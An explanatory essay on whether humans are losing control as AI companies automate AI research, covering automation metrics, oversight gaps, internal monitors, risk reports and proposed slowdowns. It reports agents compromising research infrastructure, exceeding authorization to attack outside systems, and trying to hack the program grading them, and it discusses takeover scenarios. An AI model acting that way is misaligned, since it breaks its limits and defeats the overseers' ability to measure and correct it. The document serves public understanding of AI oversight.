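AI companies are the best place to see which research decisions people still make, because they use AI heavily in their own research and publish figures about it. But according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

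### How much of the work AI does

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for fewer hours in total than its people worked.

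An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours, roughly what one agent per employee would add up to if it ran day and night. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, writes that the agents produce more than three days of research output for each day that people work, but OpenAI measured running time, not output. Its total counts eight hours spent failing to fix a bug as a whole workday, and a week's work done in an hour as an eighth of one.

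Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic counted only lines that it could trace to Claude, so the true share may be higher. The typical engineer also merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Neither figure shows who decided what to build. Claude may write all of the code both for an engineer who describes a program in detail and for one who just asks for something faster.

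Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which it published in September 2026, comes closer to measuring decisions. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. The scale rates how far AI has automated each task:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
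| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up | Nearly everything |
| 2: assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| 3: collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and put the parts together |
| 4: leads | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
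| 5: autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so Claude collaborated on roughly another two-thirds (level 3). Anthropic found no work at level 5.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. Epoch AI calls ratings on this scale "quite subjective". The difference between levels 3 and 4 depends on whether somebody directed the work closely or only supervised it, which a few messages may not show. The 26% also combines many kinds of work, so the share could be much higher for writing code than for choosing goals. Even at level 4, a person makes the original request and approves the result.

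### Choosing the question and the approach

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It also used Epoch AI's categories to sort its agents' text by type of work, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence about who makes the plans, because an agent could decide to switch methods in a single sentence and then write thousands of lines of code.

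Anthropic reports that people no longer have to give Claude the method but still have to give it the goal, because large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals. It compares the work with an employee's career. A new engineer might have to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one might have to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and would choose the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

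Anthropic's much larger study of its coding agent, Claude Code, found a similar division. The study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

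Claude therefore made about 30% of the planning decisions, but the percentages don't measure how important each decision was. A user who chooses the project and leaves Claude to make three smaller choices has made only a quarter of the planning decisions. The users also included managers, lawyers and accountants, so their habits may differ from those of AI researchers. The study left out sessions that ran without a user taking part, in which people presumably decide less.

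Users who knew more about a task delegated more of it. A typical instruction from an expert led Claude to take 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. People may be able to hand over more of the execution because they know exactly what they want, and handing it over doesn't necessarily mean they have lost track of the work.

OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says the system would work under human supervision, while Kahn says it could set its own research questions. If Kahn is right and OpenAI succeeds, people would give up part of their control over which questions to research, the decision they have kept most firmly.

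### Choosing the next experiment

Once researchers have a question and an approach, much of their work is deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested how well Claude makes these decisions. It reviewed real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models only what had happened up to that moment and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

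Anthropic compared its models with the researcher at moments it had selected because the researcher made a poor choice. Its best model in November 2025 did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and its best model in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

Suppose that researchers choose badly at a share *d* of all steps and well at the rest. The newer model would then have the better idea at this share of steps:

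0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

This reaches one-half only when *d* is about 0.68. Claude would therefore match the researchers overall only if they chose badly about two-thirds of the time, which seems unlikely for experts. The calculation is rough because many real choices are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

A Claude model might also prefer another Claude's suggestions, although the 20% result shows that the judge didn't always do so. More seriously, nobody carried out the suggestions, so the judge knew where the researcher's choice had led but had to guess where Claude's would have led. The test is better evidence that Claude is improving than that it already chooses better than people.

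In another experiment, Anthropic let agents choose every step. It gave them an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a result of 70% would recover half the gap.

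Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using a total of 800 hours of running time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

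The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had similar freedom but no score to improve, and they gave up on their hypotheses too early. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that AI systems can choose experiments well when they can measure their progress, and much less well when they first have to work out what counts as progress.

People also still correct agents during fairly routine work. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure doesn't distinguish between rescuing a project and changing a small detail. It also leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, where judgement may matter most.

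### Scaling up and stopping

OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems, and there is evidence that they have used this power. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for deployment.

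People still decided how to use the computing power, but restricting work on one model did not necessarily slow the research as a whole. On August 7, OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra model because of early evidence about its hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power for Astra-class work fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

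Deciding when to stop also requires a good estimate of what the system can do. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Claude had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so the conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

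METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer was a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% had to give the same answer. Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four agreed the chance was below 50% and one never answered directly. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them in this case, but it warned that following up only with the people who see more risk could bias the results. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for a chance of less than 1%.

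METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. The review wasn't fully independent because Anthropic could veto its publication, though Anthropic removed nothing from it.

METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, AI progress could become far faster even with people still choosing the direction. Those people might then not have time to think about their choices.

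In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). By then, Claude had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

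### When approval becomes a formality

A person can have the final say over a result without checking it carefully. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code. If there is now eight times as much code, reading it at the same pace takes the whole working day. Anthropic has run into this bottleneck. People could cope by reading less carefully, which is hard to detect because a careless approval looks the same as a careful one.

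Approval is a formality when the approver would have said yes however bad the work was. Counting how often people say no isn't enough to find out. Imagine two teams that each review 1,000 changes:

| | Changes with serious flaws | Flawed changes that reviewers reject | Flawed changes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless reviewers, poor work | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Careful reviewers, good work | 5 | 4 | 1 |

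The two teams reject almost the same number of changes, but one lets through 45 times as many serious flaws. A company can tell which team it has only by looking for flaws the reviewers missed, for example by rechecking a sample of approved changes or planting known errors.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure, a retrospective study of how effective oversight has been. They expect it to take more effort than their other oversight measures. Companies could more easily start by recording how often they use AI in high-stakes decisions, how their researchers spend their time, and what their AI systems have permission to do. The measures are most useful together. For example, Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in the AI's work.

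The "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check more results, and because AI agents leave much more detailed records than people do. It could also widen the gap, because AI systems produce more work to check and some of it may be too difficult for people to follow.

The figures that Anthropic has published don't show whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Its employees correct Claude less often than they did a year ago, which could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes or that employees notice fewer of them. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor screened all of their actions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents'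 work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. The low numbers could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot. Because so few cases reach people, oversight depends almost entirely on how well people have tested the monitors.

Reviewers also need to understand the work. Chan and colleagues worry that researchers who stop doing it themselves will lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". In the Claude Code study, when a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. This fits the worry that people who no longer know the work well will be least useful when something goes wrong, though it doesn't prove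 that the experts' knowledge made the difference.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the main challenge is to automate AI research "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process", according to Kahn. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write down as they work, and Pachocki warned that this method is becoming less reliable. A person may approve a result because the written reasoning looks sound, even though the model reached the result in a different way.

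Outsiders could check some of this if they had access. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to its own employees'. Those evaluators could rate a sample of the work behind the 26% figure themselves and look for mistakes in code that both Claude and a person had approved. Anthropic has also urged other AI companies to publish comparable figures using a public method, Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. For figures too sensitive to publish, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

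## Whether people would lose control of research

The fourth premise is that once AI systems do the inventing, people will lose at least one part of their control over research: the ability to choose its direction, to understand and check its results, or to stop it. Nobody has ever directed research as a whole, so people cannot lose that kind of control.

### How scientists coordinated before AI

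Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, thought that nobody could direct research. In *The Republic of science* (Polanyi, 1962), he compares scientists to people working on a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works alone, hardly any will fit together. But if they work in sight of one another, each can respond to the piece somebody has just placed, and they finish quickly without anyone giving orders. Scientists do the same when they read each other's results and choose their own next problem. Polanyi argued that an authority trying to direct them would bring science almost to a standstill, because the whole group could then achieve no more than its director.

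He also doubted that anyone could steer science towards useful inventions, because nobody can foresee them. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he argued. In January 1945 a BBC programme asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, and the first atomic bomb exploded later that year.

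Scientists divide up the checking too. According to *The Republic of Science*, no scientist understands more than a tiny fraction of science, but each can usually judge the fields next to their own. These overlaps form chains from astronomy to medicine, so scientists can accept results from distant fields by relying on other scientists' judgment.

Polanyi excluded from his argument the research that companies and governments run, where managers set goals, yet most advanced AI comes from companies. He probably also underestimated how far funding can steer scientists. But he was right that science as a whole has no central command, so there is none for AI to take over. People could still lose their part in choosing problems and checking results, along with the power to intervene. Governments have sometimes used that power badly, as when the Soviet Union stopped genetics research for 25 years.

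People could lose their role in research even if nobody took it from them. If AI systems solved a thousand problems for every one that a person solved, people would have little to do, because each problem would be solved by the time they noticed it. The chains of judgement, in which researchers in each field assess work in the next, could also break. If AI systems did all the work in several neighbouring fields, there might be nobody left who knew enough about one of them to judge the next.

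### Four ways to lose control

The simplest way for people to lose control of research is for results to arrive faster than they can check them, as code already has at Anthropic. Staff then have to either hold back a growing backlog of results or accept them unread.

People don't need to read everything, though. Polanyi's scientists never did, and a laboratory can check a sample or use software such as Lean to check proofs. Unread results may also be worth less than they seem. "Could AI slow science?", a July 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a "production-progress paradox" in which scientists publish more and more papers without making faster progress.

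But a backlog holds research back only if people are the ones who use the results. In AI research, one system can build on another's results without any person reading them.

Yampolskiy worries more about the kind of results than their number, because he thinks people can't test a truly novel result in advance the way they can test a narrow tool. On The Great Simplification in September 2026, he added that an advanced system may already be dangerous during testing, before anyone has decided whether to release it. He compared controlling a superintelligent system to building a perpetual motion machine, because the safeguards would have to work every time.

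However, nobody in 1905 could have tested what the theory of relativity would lead to either. People usually try a new invention on a small scale first, and they accept mistakes they can correct. Safeguards have to be perfect only if one failure could be irreversible. Yampolskiy thinks a failure could be irreversible because of the difference in power between AI and people. Nobody has found a way to make people completely safe, but a group can restrain one person because all people are about equally intelligent. He doesn't expect any group to restrain something far more intelligent than all its members combined. His argument therefore depends on how much power a system would gain from intelligence alone.

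A third possibility is that companies lose ground to their competitors if they keep people involved. According to Yampolskiy, each company thinks it would gain nothing by stopping, because the others would carry on and replace it.

Competition can also reward caution. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when new employees have chosen Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic's strategy encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

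A lot depends on whether each company would slow down if it knew its rivals had. Only an outside authority could stop a company that would keep racing anyway. A company that would rather slow down with the others needs only reliable evidence that they have done so. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if it had such evidence. Yampolskiy thinks political leaders should want the same, because anyone who builds a system they can't control loses power too.

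An AI system might pursue its own aims. In 2026, AI agents being tested went beyond what people had authorized, and in some cases attacked other organizations' systems. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that one group of agents also tried to hack the program grading them.

Agents that try to raise their own scores may only be doing what their training rewarded, rather than pursuing aims of their own in any deep sense. This makes little difference to control, because nobody wanted them to attack anything. A better reason to doubt that people would lose control is that people found out and stopped the agents, and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though he doesn't show how he arrived at that period. Yampolskiy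 is more worried about incidents that nobody has detected yet.

AI that doesn't pursue goals would remove this last danger, but people could still lose control in the other three ways.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known case that people will stay in control is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). It argues that AI will transform the economy and society gradually, over decades, and that people can manage it with methods much like those they already use. Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

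They first distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A system that can design a pathogen has no power to release one unless it can also use a laboratory or get people to help. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't automatically bring more power, though Yampolskiy seems to assume that it does. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their prediction that control will "primarily be in the hands of people and organizations", and that a growing share of people's work will be directing and controlling AI.

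Their second argument is that new technology takes a long time to have an effect. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists the stages they have in mind:

1. **Invention:** researchers find a new method, such as a better way to train AI models.
2. **Innovation:** companies turn it into products.
3. **Adoption:** people and firms decide to use the products.
4. **Diffusion:** organizations, laws and habits change to make good use of them.

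Inventors often need lessons from the later stages before they can progress further. Second Thoughts compares AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars. After about twenty years of development, the cars still couldn't take passengers on freeways or in snow when the comparison was published, because engineers had to test each stage on real roads. If most inventions are more like self-driving cars than chess, people will have time to notice problems and respond.

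Narayanan and Kapoor's third argument is that people have many ways to control a system without reviewing everything it does or trusting it to share their values. Engineers can limit its permissions to what the task requires, monitor it, audit its work and build in automatic shut-offs. For example, an agent that runs a chemistry laboratory might be allowed to order only the chemicals on an approved list. They also expect that people will give a system important tasks only after it has done well on less important ones, so a badly flawed system should fail early. They want governments to focus on reducing uncertainty about AI and on making society more resilient when something goes wrong.

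The essay has prompted many replies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its success but doesn't show that it is wrong. A commenter on another version of that reply, *AI is not normal technology*, points out that the blogger Scott Alexander had already made a similar case in "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects to the name because, on its reading, Narayanan expects AI systems to be able to replace people in much of what they do within a few decades. If so, "normal" seems the wrong word even if the change is gradual.

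The essay is most convincing about inventions that have to leave the laboratory, such as new drugs and aircraft, because many people are involved before these change anything and can stop them at several points. It is least convincing about AI research, because an AI company can invent a training method, use it to build a model and put that model to work on its next project without a single customer. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that the automation of AI research would happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". If so, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy gives outsiders little protection.

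The distinction between capability and power also helps less when companies choose to grant their agents power. Companies have a commercial reason to give agents passwords, computers and permission to act without asking, and many already do. Second Thoughts notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast partly depends on people making the choices their essay recommends. The essay gives good reasons to think that people can keep control of most research, but they may not take the necessary precautions.

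### Who could end up in control

If people in general lose control of research, AI systems need not be the ones to gain it. A small number of people could have it instead. Anthropic describes three possible futures, which differ in who would make the important decisions:

| Future | Who chooses the direction? | Who checks the results? | Who could stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stops improving, but its use spreads | People, as now | People, with help from AI | Companies and governments |
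| AI does most of the research, but people direct it | People at a few organizations | Those people, relying heavily on AI | Those organizations, and governments if they know enough |
| AI systems build their own successors | Mostly AI systems | AI systems, with people overseeing them | People, if their oversight still works |

Anthropic thinks the first future is unlikely and that AI is probably heading for the second, in which 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Strictly speaking, the fourth premise would be false in that future because people would still choose what to invent, but most people would have no say. Anthropic warns that a government could use this kind of power to watch its entire population.

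Companies already have an economic incentive to keep the means of research to themselves. When Cockburn, Henderson and Stern described deep learning as a method of inventing, they also predicted that companies would race to acquire large datasets and keep them private, since whoever had the data could do research that others couldn't. They suggested policies to encourage data sharing. Computing power creates a similar advantage and is harder to share, because two laboratories can use the same data at once but not the same processors.

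Automation could also remove an unplanned check on research. Large research projects have always needed many skilled people, who can object, tell the public or resign. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, report that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. A company whose AI agents did most of the work would depend much less on employees like these.

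In the third future, people would mainly oversee what Anthropic calls a "virtual lab" run by AI systems. The faults that today's models occasionally show might get worse as each model builds the next. Suppose that every new generation has a 1% chance of acquiring a serious fault that nobody notices. The chance that this happens at least once in *n* generations is

1 − 0.99^n

which is about 10% for ten generations and 40% for fifty. If people caught nine out of ten of these faults, the figure for fifty generations would fall to about 5%. The calculation assumes that the chances are independent and that later models don't repair earlier faults. They might repair them, since Anthropic also considers it possible that capable models will find better ways to make AI safe. It admits that people may not be able to tell which of these is happening.

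Good had this future in mind when he required the machine to be docile, and the fourth premise is most likely to be true in it. In the second future, the danger is that too few people have control.

### Waiting periods and human decisions

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for a law. The most specific would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a powerful new model before using it to develop more advanced ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the reaction from accelerating. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own new models if they advance the state of the art, except for safety work.

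Suppose a company currently takes 90 days to build each new model with the help of the last one. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days, which makes little difference. But if AI shortened the building time to 10 days, the same wait would more than double the cycle, and a 60-day wait would make it seven times as long. A company that waited 60 days each time could complete only about six cycles a year, however fast the AI became. A waiting period therefore sets a minimum time per cycle, which in Ord's analysis prevents an explosion from becoming infinitely fast.

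The waiting period has gaps, though. Under Anthropic's rule, older models can keep doing research while the new one waits. A company could also improve the software around an existing model, so a law would have to define what counts as a new one. Most importantly, the wait helps only if people use the time to study the new model and are willing to reject it.

In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, supports laws to keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". He worries that fear of self-improvement will lead to much broader rules, which treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous and ban progress in important fields such as biomedicine. A law could reduce this problem by listing the decisions that a person must make, such as whether to train a larger model or let a new one direct research,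 and leaving the rest to the company. It would be harder to ensure that the person thinks carefully about those decisions before signing off on them.

### Outside evaluators and safety cases

Outsiders can check whether the people who sign are really in control. Amodei compares the evaluators that Anthropic promised in September to the government supervisors who work alongside staff at some banks. OpenAI made the same promise. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

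METR soon published a study that shows what such evaluators can contribute. It found that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders could not have worked this out from public data, and they can't fully check it because Anthropic removed a lot of data from the public version. Sceptics, including a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticized the study for the missing data or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster.

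thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have fallen short of their promise, because both have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and inconvenient. Evaluators also have no power to stop anything by themselves. They help people to understand and check research, but somebody else has to act on what they find. Amodei's proposed law would give the government authority to block a model that failed independent safety tests, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* explains.

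If Yampolskiy is right that a model can be dangerous during testing, even that would come too late. A company could instead be required to present a safety case before training starts. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system will be safe enough for a particular use. Amodei's principles would similarly require companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and to meet set safety standards before going further.

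A safety case for an untrained model is hard to write because nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. A company would have to show that its safeguards would still work if the model turned out much more capable than expected, or promise to pause training at certain points to test it. thezvi doubts that anyone can write requirements an uncooperative company couldn't get around. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote a safety framework to satisfy a California law, separate from the policy it actually follows.

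Some critics worry more about whoever enforces the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei writes pages about making AI trustworthy but nothing about how to ensure the same of the officials who would be able to shut it down. He adds that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing rules that keep out competitors. Both concerns are reasons to limit officials' powers and let courts review their decisions. But leaving the decision to the companies would also give a small group great power with little oversight.

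### An agreed slowdown

In their July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees asked the government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down later but did not demand an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, support preparing for this as long as the preparations would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

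Amodei went further in September and called for AI companies to slow down. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He writes that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

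The main drawback of slowing down is that the benefits arrive later. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so if he is right, many people could die because of a long delay. Some opponents of a slowdown also doubt that the danger is close. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is a reason to doubt that an explosion is imminent, but people could lose control of research without one if they stopped checking the results.

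The other difficulty is China. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, American companies couldn't take an extra year or two without losing their lead unless China also slowed down or the United States held it back. Amodei wants both, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his support for restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The two aims conflict to some extent, because China is less likely to cooperate with a plan partly meant to keep it behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

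Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. Anthropic points out that training a model is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. The parties would have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have solved similar problems, for example in the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but building the necessary systems and trust took decades.

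The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's September proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. Musk, who runs xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them might reduce misuse, but it would not slow AI research inside the companies, and outsiders would know even less about that research.

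Companies have slowed down a little since then. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and make the model more reliable. It also paused general releases of new frontier models, though it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, as the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

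Some people think this is far too little. According to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until security and alignment are much better. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it would probably pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. thezvi has asked Amodei whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

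Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which makes a law more likely, but Trump could veto it. Until a law passes, each company decides how long to wait. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but no outside body can make it do so.
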